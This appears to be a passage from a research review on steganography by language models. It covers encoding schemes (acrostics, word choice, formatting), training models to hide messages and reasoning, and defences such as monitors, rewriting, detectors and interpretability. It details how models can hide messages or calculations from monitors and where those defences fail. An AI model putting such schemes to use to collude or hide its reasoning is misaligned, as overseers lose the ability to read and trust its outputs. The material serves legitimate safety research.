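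Claude may do something similar. When the researchers asked it to read word lengths and return the phrase in one step, it got six of twelve phrases exactly right, although it had never listed all the symbols correctly when that was its only task. The instructions had told it not to guess or repair anything. It may have read the lengths better in that request, or it may have misread a few digits and then chosen the nearest sensible phrase.

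Other decoders more often return the letters as written. In another run of the rule that uses every sentence, Tailor and colleagues looked at texts whose initials didn't spell the intended phrase. Claude returned the intended phrase for 106 of 177 such texts and the letters as written for two. GPT-5.4-mini returned the intended phrase for 41 of 184 and the letters as written for 90.

These recovery rates apply to short, ordinary phrases. A decoder couldn't guess a password or a bank account number from context, so the same models would probably transmit one less accurately. In their cipher test, Li and colleagues added noise to some texts so that models could rely less on context. They still found errors where a model had written something plausible instead of decoding the symbols exactly.

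### Letters compared with word choices

Tailor and colleagues also ran a larger comparison with six models and eight rules, which produced 19,200 texts. One of the additional rules used word choice to encode four binary digits, one in each of four prearranged pairs of words, such as "likely" and "probably". The two families of schemes can therefore be compared in the same models.

| Model | Sentence initials correct | Word choices correct |
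|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 85% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 66% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5% | 33% |

The percentages are for single positions. Comparing complete messages would be unfair because the word choices carried only four digits, while the initials carried a whole phrase. Even comparing single positions isn't quite fair, since an encoder that picked a word from each pair at random would get half of the choices right.

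Qwen3-4B shows the largest difference. It put fewer than a third of the initials in the right place but made four out of five word choices correctly. An acrostic test would have misled a developer about this model. Claude also did far better with words than with letters. GPT-5.4-mini was about equally good at both, which again suggests that it had more trouble following a rule than spelling.

The two Llama models did badly at both. Llama-3.1-8B chose between the words no better than chance, and Llama-3.2-3B often can't have used the required words. Avoiding letters does not help a model that cannot follow the instructions. Most of the phrases and digits that these two models got across weren't hidden. Llama-3.1-8B's decoder recovered 9.3% of all messages over the eight rules, but in 6.8% of all cases the encoder had written the message openly in the text.

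Under the word-choice rule, Qwen3-4B's decoder returned the right four digits for 205 of 241 texts in which the program read different ones. The decoder is unlikely to have guessed them, because there are 16 combinations of four digits and none is more plausible English than another. The texts probably contained the information in a form that the program didn't accept, perhaps with the words in the wrong order, so the decoder may not have had to repair an error.

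The researchers also varied the number of word choices from two to five. They counted a success if the decoder recovered the digits, every choice was correct, and the digits weren't visible in the text. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 73% to 56%, and Qwen3-4B's from 55% to 39%. If each choice carried the same independent risk, the rates for five choices would have been lower, at 46% and 22%, so mistakes cluster in word-choice schemes too.

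### More capable models

The six models are small or inexpensive versions, not their developers' most capable models. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested how well 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, follow writing rules. Each prompt gave a topic for a short text and one to twelve rules. Programs checked 36 kinds of rules, such as word counts, forbidden letters and acrostics.

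When an acrostic was the only rule, the models succeeded about 99% of the time. They succeeded only 39% of the time when they had to spell a hidden message with the first letter of the last word in each sentence. Both rules need the same knowledge of initials, so the placement of the letters can matter much more than how well a model spells. A model can choose the first word of a sentence freely and then write whatever follows from it, but it has to steer the whole sentence towards a suitable last word.

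Adding rules to the prompt lowered success on both tasks, to an average of 50% for acrostics and 20% for the messages in last words across prompts with one to twelve rules. This matters because an encoder also has to answer the question, keep to the expected length and avoid looking suspicious.

Vasileva found that failures of different rules were nearly independent. The average was 0.067 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means two rules always fail together. Acrostics and sentence counts were an exception, at 0.50, because a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks both rules. This supports the explanation that GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes were clustered because short texts lost many letters at once.

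Successes cluster in this test as well, which the averages don't show. With eight rules, the models followed each rule about 41% of the time. If every model had the same 41% chance of following every rule, they would follow all eight less than 0.1% of the time, but they did so 5.7% of the time. The strongest models produced most of these successes. GPT-5.5 followed every rule in 64% of all its texts, compared with 12% for Llama-3.1-405B.

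Asking a model to plan its text first did not help it follow more rules. It followed one or two more rules when it could check and revise its answer, or when it had five attempts and only the best counted. An encoder with enough private space to write several drafts could therefore do somewhat better than one that has to succeed on its first attempt.

### Agreeing on a rule

Vasileva told the models exactly which rule to follow, as did Tailor and colleagues. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) found that the models of its time had only rudimentary steganographic abilities, which improved markedly when the models were given explicit guidance on the method.

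Motwani and colleagues tested whether two copies of a model could pick the same scheme without communicating. At the usual settings, copies of GPT-4 agreed on the name of a simple scheme 56% of the time. They agreed on a more complex one only 16% of the time, no more often than copies of Llama 2 7B did. When they had to write the scheme as Python code, they agreed 22% of the time.

Models that agree on the name of a scheme also may not be able to carry it out. In one example, the encoder chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which GPT-4 couldn't perform unaided, while the decoder chose a Caesar cipher. Better character-level skill wouldn't have helped them, because they had chosen different schemes.

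All of these tests measure what models can do when asked to hide a message. They provide little evidence about whether a model would try to hide one unprompted. Researchers have also trained models to develop their own schemes, so the models don't need explicit instructions.

### What changes when a model can run code

*CharBench* notes that developers can partly offset models' weakness with letters by having them spell words out or by giving them a code interpreter. A code interpreter could do the extraction, the step that GPT-5.4-mini failed at. Since the model rebuilt all 72 phrases from the correct symbols, it should then decode nearly perfectly, provided it had found the right pattern.

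Code helps an encoder less. It can encrypt the message, convert it into symbols and check a draft for mistakes, such as too few sentences, but it can't by itself write a natural answer that fits the symbols. The model would still have to revise the text until it passed the check, and Vasileva's results suggest that a few attempts may not be enough when there are many requirements.

Code can also let a model carry out schemes that it realistically couldn't unaided. Once Motwani and colleagues had given GPT-4 the program, it could use a code interpreter to compute the minimum entropy couplings needed for perfectly secure steganography. It would still have needed accurate next-token probabilities to use them. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin and colleagues, 2026), which Tailor and colleagues cite, shows how access to tools can help models carry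 out sophisticated schemes.

Motwani and colleagues suggest restricting the tools models can use. A developer who doesn't want to give up code execution can instead log the code that models run. A program that counts the letters in every word of a travel guide would be easier to notice than the pattern in the guide itself.

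## Training models to hide information

A model prompted to hide information needs instructions, and a monitor that reads the prompt can find them. Someone who can change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may be able to teach it a scheme that no prompt mentions. Training might also make up for weak character-level skill, or teach schemes that don't need it.

Researchers have tried two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on texts that already contain a hidden message, which raises the probability of each token in those texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own texts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning has taught models some encoding schemes with very few errors, while reinforcement learning has had mixed results.

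### Learning from finished examples

*StegoBench* (2026) tested whether supervised fine-tuning can teach language models 18 published schemes for hiding information. Some schemes replace words, some change the grammar or structure of a text, and others use the message to guide the model's choice of tokens.

The results come as bit error rates. A bit error rate is the number of hidden bits that come out wrong, divided by the number sent. A decoder that guesses every bit has a rate of 0.5, and a perfect one has a rate of 0. At a rate of 0.01, each bit is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, a 32-bit message, enough for four characters of ordinary computer text, arrives whole with probability

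0.99³² ≈ 0.72

Training worked when the encoder could place the bits through local choices of tokens. The strongest results came from two word-substitution schemes. The rate was 0.007 to 0.032 for the one named after Chang and Clark, and 0.002 to 0.017 for the one named after Shirali. The table converts these rates into the share of messages that would arrive whole:

| Bit error rate | 32-bit message | 128-bit message |
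|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (Shirali, best) | 94% | 77% |
| 0.007 (Chang and Clark, best) | 80% | 41% |
| 0.017 (Shirali, worst) | 58% | 11% |
| 0.032 (Chang and Clark, worst) | 35% | 2% |

Sending each bit three times and taking the majority value would reduce a bit error rate of 0.01 to 0.0003, and 99% of 32-bit messages would then arrive without errors.

For comparison, when Tailor and colleagues only described a word-choice rule in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini got 15% of the choices wrong and Qwen3-4B got 20% wrong. The schemes and tests differ, so the numbers don't measure the effect of training exactly, but they suggest that training can fix prompted models' failure to follow word-choice rules reliably.

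Schemes that need control over a text's structure or token probabilities were far less reliable in *StegoBench*, and several that generate text from the message collapsed during training. How supervised fine-tuning works probably explains part of this. With word substitution, every replaceable word in a training example shows which choice goes with which bit. In a scheme that follows the model's probabilities, the right token depends on a calculation over all the candidates, but the example shows only the result, so the model would have to infer the calculation from tokens that look almost random.

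These schemes also have the best theoretical guarantees and a capacity close to the entropy of the text. They are attainable, however, since the workshop paper *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) reports adding layers to a model and training them towards the theoretical optimum.

A low bit error rate shows only that the decoder can recover the message. A model could encode every bit correctly and still write text that would look strange to a monitor.

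### One bit that reinforcement learning failed to teach

Training on finished examples requires someone to choose a scheme and produce texts that use it. Reinforcement learning could in principle avoid both steps, because it only requires rewarding the models when the message gets through. Fabien Roger reported two failed attempts at this, both with a single-bit message, in *Some negative steganography results*, an online post from 2024 or earlier.

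Roger's own experiment used a version of GPT-2. The model received a colour, red or blue, and the beginning of a film review, and had to complete the review. A second model saw only the review and guessed the colour. The two models trained together, and the first earned a reward when the guess was right. After 200 training steps with 128 reviews each, the guesses were still no better than chance.

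Two control runs showed that models could learn in this set-up. In one, Roger rewarded positive reviews instead, and the model soon wrote them. In the other, some of the reviews in the initial training data contained words related to their colour. The first model learned to use such words more often, and the second model learned to look for them.

Ryan Greenblatt ran the other experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. The model answered requests from users who had given their age as over or under 40, and a trained copy of the model guessed the age group from each answer. Greenblatt kept the answers that led to a correct guess and in which GPT-4-Turbo found no obvious hint, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle. Progress stopped after six rounds, and the guesses were never significantly better than chance. Without the filter for obvious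 hints, the guesses were right more than 70% of the time.

These failures occurred because the models had trouble getting started. At first a model writes the same kind of review for both colours, so there is nothing to detect and the rewards bear no relation to the wording. Spelling can't explain the failures, because any word that appeared more often in red reviews than in blue ones would have carried the bit, and the control runs show that the models could use words this way.

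Suppose that by accident the model starts to use "great" in 51% of red reviews and 49% of blue ones. A reader who noticed this would guess correctly 51% of the time. But in a batch of 128 reviews, the share of correct guesses varies by about 4.4 percentage points through luck alone:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 128) ≈ 0.044

A one-point advantage is hard to detect in that much noise, and the model may stop producing the pattern before the reader learns to use it. In the control run, the planted words gave both models a difference large enough to learn from.

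Reinforcement learning also provides much less information than supervised training. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that a supervised example supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, whereas common forms of reinforcement learning supply about one bit per attempt, because the model gets only one reward at the end. If no attempt earns a reward, the model learns nothing. In Roger's experiment, lucky guesses earned rewards about half the time, but by this estimate 25,600 reviews could supply at most about 25,600 bits, and nearly all of those would be noise.

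Roger thinks a better set-up would very likely succeed in teaching steganography through reinforcement learning. The experiments took a couple of days, and Roger had little experience with the method. A commenter objected that neither experiment included a hidden scheme that the same training could teach, so the set-up might have caused the failure. Greenblatt replied that the substitute for reinforcement learning was weak and perhaps badly tuned. An edit from October 2024 cites another team's positive results and suggests that they may be partly due to messages with a more natural connection to the cover text.

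*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025) also reported more success than Roger's experiments. It used reinforcement learning to train models to develop their own schemes, and tested prompted models too. In one set-up, an encoder had to convey a colour to a decoder, and both earned rewards when the decoder named it correctly. In preliminary results, trained open models reached up to 60% accuracy on 4-bit messages. With 16 equally likely messages, guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 15 messages, 60% accuracy would mean that each message conveyed about 1.5 bits.

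Closed commercial models did better with a prompt alone than the weaker models did with training. They got messages of up to 24 bits past the monitor, with accuracy of up to 65%. Training therefore did not make up for a weaker model's lower general ability, at least with the amount used in these experiments.

### When the model already has a rule

Reinforcement learning works much better when the model doesn't have to discover the scheme. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to track a coin through a series of flips. The model wrote out its steps but lost reward whenever it used the usual names for the sides of the coin. Almost any other labels would have worked, yet only one of three final runs found a solution. When the prompt suggested substitutes, the model learned quickly and consistently. Adding ready-made solutions to the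 training also sped up learning, and adding more of them helped more.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, a rule for hiding values in the formatting of its answers. The rule didn't involve spelling. GPT-5-mini read each answer without being told the rule and gave it a suspicion score *s* from 1 to 10. Apart from a small bonus for a well-formed answer, the reward was

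reward = *a* × (1 − 0.9 × (*s* − 1)/9)

where *a* is the share of hidden values that a program could read correctly. A perfectly encoded message thus earned the full reward if it looked innocent and a tenth of it if it looked very suspicious. Within about 100 training steps, the model hid five given values almost without error, and the average suspicion score fell from 2.6 to 1.1.

At 64 answers per step, this took about 6,400 answers, a quarter of the number of reviews in Roger's failed run. Qwen is far more capable than GPT-2, so the rule doesn't account for the whole difference. Qwen also succeeded when it had to invent a scheme itself. It wrote down a rule and applied it, and a fresh copy of the model used the rule to decode the answer. After 140 steps, the copy recovered 99% of the values. Roger's models had to agree on a scheme through trial and error, which wasn't necessary here because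 the copy could read the rule.

### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

In those runs, the model received the values it had to hide. To reason in secret, a model would have to calculate the values as it wrote, using the ones it had already hidden as notes. Schulz and colleagues tested this with the same formatting rule. The model had to track a switch through five instructions, each to flip it or leave it as it was, and hide the switch's state after each one.

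After 760 steps, only 69% of the hidden states were correct. The first was always right, and from the third onwards the model was close to guessing. A model that worked out two states without notes and guessed the other three would score about the same:

(100 + 100 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 5 = 70%

The formatting rule can't have been the obstacle, since the model had mastered it for values it was given. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in reading the last hidden value, updating it, hiding the new one and continuing the visible answer all at once. They didn't design their experiments to test this hypothesis.

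Supervised fine-tuning worked better. Six models learned to hide nine values in formatted text, which were either values they had been given or the running results of a small sum. The table shows how many training steps the models needed to get 95% of the values right.

| Model | Parameters | Given values | Calculated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning-30B | 30 billion | 2,100 | not within 21,000 |
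| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion | 700 | 6,800 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 1,000 | not within 10,000 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 1,000 | not within 2,000 |

Qwen's progress on calculated values would have been easy to miss in a test that scored only complete sequences. For the first 4,300 steps it never got all nine values right, and until about step 9,500 it did so less than 10% of the time. Within another 900 steps, it did so more than 90% of the time. Its accuracy on single values had been rising slowly all along. The formula *p*^*L* predicts this pattern, since 60% accuracy per value gives a complete sequence only 1% of the time, and 99% accuracy gives one 91% of the time.

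Schulz and colleagues tested whether the trained models used their hidden notes by changing one hidden value and letting the model continue. When the change came after the fourth value, 80% to 95% of Qwen's later values followed the error. When the change came earlier, Qwen returned to the correct results more often, so it could still do the first few steps without notes. Nemotron-3-Super, which had the same training, relied on its notes much less.

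Hidden calculation was easy in one setting, a packing puzzle whose answer lists many arbitrary attempts. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy from chance to 100% in about 20 steps. Without any such training, GPT-5.5 gave the right final result 92% of the time when the prompt included instructions and examples, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything else. Because the attempts are supposed to be arbitrary, the model can choose them to suit the hidden values without making the visible answer worse. Schulz and colleagues point out that the work of AI agents involves many such choices, such as variable names in code.

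### Larger models

Model size had little effect on how well models learned from finished examples. In *StegoBench*, small and mid-sized models often matched larger ones on the schemes they could be trained to use. In the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, the smallest model took the longest to learn to hide given values, but the second smallest was the fastest, and Inkling needed twice as many steps as a model with less than 4% of its parameters. The six models come from four families and their training settings differed somewhat, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of size. Inkling's failure on calculated values is also weak evidence about the effect of size, because its run was much shorter than most of the others.

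Size may matter more when a model has to discover how to use a scheme. Schulz and colleagues repeated the packing puzzle with a rule in the prompt, but rewarded the model only for the final result of the hidden calculation and gave a smaller reward if the answer looked suspicious. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance for all 40 steps. The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30 and also started to hide the intermediate values correctly, although it wasn't rewarded for that. Its answers were still fairly conspicuous, with an average suspicion score of 5.2. This comparison covers only two models. In the coin experiment, a few quick runs with a 7-billion-parameter model gave about the same results as the 3-billion-parameter one.

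Prompted tests had also shown that bigger models aren't always better at hiding messages. The training results are more worrying for a developer, because they mean that a small model can hide messages badly when prompted and still be unsafe. Someone who downloads its weights could train it on a word-substitution scheme at modest cost.

### Deliberate training and accidental learning

Token-level schemes don't have to depend on letters, and models can learn to use some of them well. But the models in *StegoBench* learned from texts prepared for the purpose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed about 8,000 prepared answers (500 steps with 16 answers each) before it hid given values reliably. A company's ordinary training data is unlikely to contain thousands of texts paired with the secret messages inside them. These results show that a person could deliberately teach a model such a scheme, but they are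 no evidence that a model would pick one up by itself.

Reinforcement learning is the more plausible route to accidental learning, because developers already use it widely and it rewards any strategy that succeeds. Roger's failures suggest that weak set-ups seldom discover a hidden scheme from scratch, but they don't rule it out for large companies, which train better models for much longer. In two other studies, models developed codes without being given one. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found that a small model replaced words in its reasoning with its own codes when training penalised those words. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that some of the most capable models developed hidden signals without training, using feedback on whether their partner had guessed a secret correctly.

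Neither result depended on better spelling, which weakens the case for using letter tests as an early warning. A model could learn to hide messages in its choice of words while its score on counting letters stayed the same. To notice the change, a developer would have to test directly for hidden messages after each round of training.

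## When the monitor is weak at letters too

The monitor in such a test will often be another language model, which may miss a clumsy acrostic because it is weak at letters too. The decoder often shares this weakness, so the result depends on the difference in letter-level skill between the monitor and the decoder.

### Two readers of the same text

Take a twelve-letter acrostic without mistakes, and suppose that both readers know where to look. If reading mistakes are independent, a reader with 99% accuracy per letter gets the whole message 89% of the time, and a reader with 90% accuracy gets it 28% of the time. If the better reader is the decoder and the worse one is the monitor, the message gets through with probability

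0.89 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.64

| Decoder's accuracy per letter | Monitor's accuracy per letter | Only the decoder reads the message |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 99% | 99% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 3% |

In this example, more messages reach the decoder unnoticed when it and the monitor are equally poor readers than when they are equally good, so a shared weakness can help messages get through. The effect is limited. If each independently reads the whole message with probability *s*, the share that the decoder reads and the monitor misses is *s*(1 − *s*), which never exceeds 25%. That share falls towards zero when both read very badly, because the decoder then fails too, and also when they are copies of one model that misread the same letters.

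The calculation understates the monitor's usefulness in one way, because a monitor needs only a reason for suspicion, not the exact message a decoder needs. At 90% accuracy per letter, it reads at least ten of the twelve letters in "meet at eleven" correctly 89% of the time, and the message is still alarming with two letters wrong.

In another way the calculation is too generous to the monitor, which normally doesn't have the rule for extracting the symbols. Lacking the rule can hurt a monitor much more than reading letters poorly. In tests by Tailor and colleagues, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered more than ten times as many phrases when it had the rule.

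Motwani and colleagues concluded from their tests that, as models improve, colluding models may gain an advantage even over an equally capable monitor. A difference in spelling ability can't explain that trend, because the decoder and the monitor were copies of the same model.

### Usable information

An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but it is useless to a reader without the key. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which is the improvement that a text brings to a particular reader on a particular task. If *U* is the best score the reader can achieve, such as the percentage of correct answers, the usable information is

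*I* = *U*(with the text) − *U*(without the text)

The steganographic gap compares the intended receiver with an equally able reader who lacks the scheme:

gap = *I*(receiver) − *I*(reader without the scheme)

Suppose both readers answer 50% of some questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver answers 80% correctly and the other reader 55%. Their gains are 30 and 5 points, so the gap is 25 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 25/30, or 0.83, which means the other reader misses 83% of the benefit the receiver gets from the text.

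Because the measure is based on what readers do with a text, it could expose even a perfectly secure scheme, as long as the message affects the receiver's answers. However, somebody has to choose the right questions, because a hidden message that is irrelevant to them produces no gap.

### What a cipher costs a monitor

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write out its reasoning on several tasks. They encoded some of the words with the ROT13 cipher and gave the result to the monitors, while the receiver got the plain version. No model hid or decoded a message for a partner, so the experiment shows only how much the cipher reduced the monitors' performance. The monitors had to answer immediately, without writing out a translation.

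The table gives the normalised gap for two monitors, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, on two tasks. One task is to track a series of coin flips. The other is school mathematics, with the numbers written as words so that the cipher affected them too.

| Average share of words in ROT13 | Coin, 14B | Coin, 3B | Mathematics, 14B | Mathematics, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.32 |
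| 20% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the coin task, the weaker monitor usually missed more. With half the words in ROT13, the larger model was right 91% of the time and the smaller one 82%. The exception is the last row, where the smaller model scored 59% and the larger one was at chance.

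The mathematics columns are harder to interpret. With half of the words in ROT13, the two monitors have nearly the same gap, but the larger one answered 67% of the questions correctly and the smaller one only 49%. The gap doesn't show this difference because it compares each model with its own score without the reasoning, which was 32% for the larger model and 15% for the smaller one, so both gained about 35 points. The negative gaps have the same cause, since the smaller model had more to gain from reasoning it could read. A developer choosing a monitor should look at its accuracy as well as the gap.

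A cipher can hide some information from a monitor while leaving other information readable. ROT13 doesn't change digits. When the researchers left the numbers as digits, a monitor the same size as the receiver solved the mathematics problems almost as well from fully enciphered reasoning as from plain reasoning, with a gap of less than one percentage point. On a set of harder questions, mostly scientific, the gap was 2.5 points. But when the monitor had to tell whether the same kind of text mentioned being in a test, the gap was 37 points.

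### Stronger monitors that read less

A monitor's general ability doesn't always predict how well it reads a cipher. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model wrote programs with a backdoor, and the reasoning contained the secret input that would trigger it. These are the shares of secrets that different readers extracted after the model had trained on 5,000 examples:

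| Reader | Secrets extracted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 trained on the cipher | 87% |
| Ordinary GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |

Without any training on the cipher, the ordinary GPT-4.1 read the secrets almost as well as the trained version. GPT-5, a newer and generally more capable model, did worst. The researchers suggest that models from one family may share habits that help them read each other's ciphers, or that GPT-5 has stricter safeguards. In the second case, GPT-5 may have been able to read the text but refused to extract the secret.

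After 6,000 examples, GPT-5 extracted nothing, so its normalised gap reached the maximum of 1. But the trained model extracted only 24%, so the normalised gap can be high even when little information gets through.

Monitors can also fail when the hidden message doesn't depend on letters. The researchers trained small models to track the coin using codewords, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. For a model that used four codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the monitor had learned none of them and 0.29 when it had learned two. For a model that used only two codewords, the gap was 0.70 when the monitor had learned neither. Giving a monitor more time to reason about the text narrowed the gap and helped it work out the codewords' meanings more often.

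### Gaps without a hidden message

A monitor that is worse than the receiver can produce a gap even when nobody has hidden anything. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a noisy measurement of a coin toss. The true value is 0 or 1, and random noise moves the measurement up or down. A reader that answers "1" whenever the measurement is above ½ is right 69% of the time. A reader that can't use the measurement and always answers "1" is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 percentage points, although the measurement contains no message.

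The same could happen with letters. If a model explains the solution to a crossword, a monitor that can't count letters will benefit less from the explanation than one that can. The researchers recommend comparing several monitors of different ability. If the gap persists with capable monitors, a hidden message is more likely.

Acrostics and word-length codes were not tested, so the results don't show how much a monitor's poor spelling helps those schemes. The ROT13 results come closest, but ROT13 text is visibly strange, whereas a monitor has to detect an acrostic before it can try to read it.

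### Programs that read letters exactly

A developer can avoid the problem for character-level schemes by using an ordinary program, which reads letters exactly. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a similar program on messages hidden in invisible characters, which a computer stores but doesn't display. The program flagged all 104 messages in the main comparison, and a clean-up step destroyed every one. The clean-up had no effect on messages hidden in the choice of words.

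Invisible characters are an easy target because ordinary English text has little use for them. Every text has initials, though, so a program that checks for acrostics must decide which ones mean something. Suppose that the initials of a twelve-sentence text are random, and that the program looks for any of 1,000 three-letter words. There are 26³ = 17,576 combinations of three letters and ten places where a word could start, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

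1 − (1 − 1,000/17,576)¹⁰ ≈ 0.44

With a list of 40,000 eight-letter words, the chance falls to about one in a million. Real initials aren't random, but the difference is so large that the conclusion should still hold. A program can easily catch a long acrostic in plain English, but a very short one is hard to distinguish from coincidence.

A program still misses any pattern that isn't on its list, as Tailor and colleagues' program did at first. Even a monitor that can't spell could help by suggesting new patterns for the program to check.

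### Rewriting every text

Another defence is to have a second model reword each text before anyone receives it. The second model can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Changing the words changes their initials and lengths, so rewording should work against character-level schemes as well as schemes that hide a message in the choice between synonyms such as "big" and "large".

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested this in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* against the strongest schemes they could build. Their encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models, which should make them better at hiding messages than a model working alone. Under the right conditions, rewriting limited even the best scheme to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, twelve random letters would need about 19 kilobytes, or 3,500 words.

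These tests deliberately used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, as the rewriter, while most of the prompt-based schemes used GPT-4. A rewriter that can read a hidden message might preserve it, so weakness is an advantage in a rewriter, although it is a disadvantage in a monitor.

### What rewriting can't remove

Rewriting has a limit that better wording can't overcome. If a text has one definite meaning, its entropy has two parts:

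*H*(text) = *H*(meaning) + *H*(wording, given the meaning)

Suppose a model recommends one of four equally suitable towns for a holiday and can phrase each recommendation in 1,000 equally likely ways. The choice of town carries 2 bits and the choice of wording about 10. An ideal rewriter keeps the town but chooses new wording independently of the original wording, so the receiver can learn at most 2 bits.

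Motwani and colleagues prove that, in general, the capacity after ideal rewriting is at most the entropy of the meaning. A model may not be able to reach this limit, but a rewriter can't lower it without changing what the text says, such as which town it recommends. They point out that such changes can spoil the model's work, and that a monitor may be unable to tell whether a choice of content serves the task or a hidden purpose.

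Real rewriters fall short of the ideal in both directions. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and to signal each applicant's nationality in the summary. The model then had to accept or reject the loan based on the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality determined the right decision, while the financial details alone allowed only about 70% accuracy. They tried six signals and two rewriters, one that stayed close to the original and one instructed to disrupt every possible signal.

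| Signal | No rewriting | Light rewriting | Thorough rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

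Light rewriting left most of the signals readable, even the capital letters, which a simple program would have caught. Thorough rewriting disrupted the first four, but the last two survived because they were part of the meaning.

Thorough rewriting also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for light rewriting. In one case it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. It tended to replace exact figures with vague descriptions. A model that judged rewritten summaries containing no signal became more likely to accept loans.

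These results weaken a test that Anthropic has used to look for hidden reasoning. The company trains one copy of a model on the original reasoning and another on a reworded version. If both perform equally well, it concludes that the first copy did not depend on a hidden code. But they would also perform equally well if the code survived the rewording, and the second copy could perform worse because the rewording damaged the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues caution that they planted their signals deliberately, so codes that arise during ordinary training may be easier to disrupt.

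The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals, at 27 to 52 points, but the largest gap, for the signal in the headings, was overstated. The reader without the scheme got only 48% of those decisions right, apparently because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. It got 65% right when it first rewrote each summary in its own style.

A rewriter can also help the monitor understand a text. In the coin task with four codewords, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small rewriter for narrowing the gap without changing the receiver's answer. The monitor's gain from the text rose from 4 to 48 points while the receiver's stayed at 51, so the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. This training requires a receiver that understands the code. If a developer suspects a model of leaving notes for itself, that model can serve as the receiver.

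### Rewriting only suspicious texts

Because rewriting costs money and can damage good answers, a company might prefer to rewrite only the texts that a detector flags. Dimgba and Williams tested how this affects protection. They used programs to hide messages in answers from two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. One scheme put a bit into nearly every choice of token, and another put one to four bits into a few synonyms. The third used invisible characters, which a separate scanner and clean-up step handled.

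The table shows how many of 104 messages of each kind the defence stopped, and how many of 104 clean answers it changed. The researchers set one detector to be sensitive and the other to raise very few false alarms.

| | Every text treated | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token choices | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible characters | 104 | 104 | 104 |
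| Clean answers changed | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriter could destroy nearly every synonym message, but the cautious detector almost never flagged one. The detector relied mainly on how probable two small models found the text. A scheme that interferes with nearly every token changes those probabilities in many places, whereas a few synonyms hardly change them. Given one clean answer and one with a hidden message, the detector scored the one with the message higher 99% of the time when the message was hidden in token choices, but only 73% of the time when it was hidden in synonyms.

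If the rates stayed the same, a company that produces a million clean answers a day would change about 10,000 of them with the cautious detector and more than 330,000 with the sensitive one. The synonym messages that got through were small, at most four bits each. That is enough for a prearranged signal, but sending the twelve random letters would take at least 15 such texts.

In another test with the sensitive detector, the researchers let a sender respond to failure over four rounds. A sender that could switch between token choices and synonyms got 12 of 48 messages through in the last round, compared with 6 for a sender that never changed. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every message that got through was hidden in synonyms.

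None of this depended on the detector's ability to spell. Better character-level skill would not have helped it notice the synonyms, and the cautious detector's scanner completely stopped only the character-based scheme.

### Reading the model instead of the text

A developer with access to a model's internal states may not need to decode its text. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) tested this on a model that reasoned in ROT13. Fang and Marks first tried to get such reasoning from open models by prompting. Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models all failed, even when the question was only to name the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded, but its internal states aren't public.

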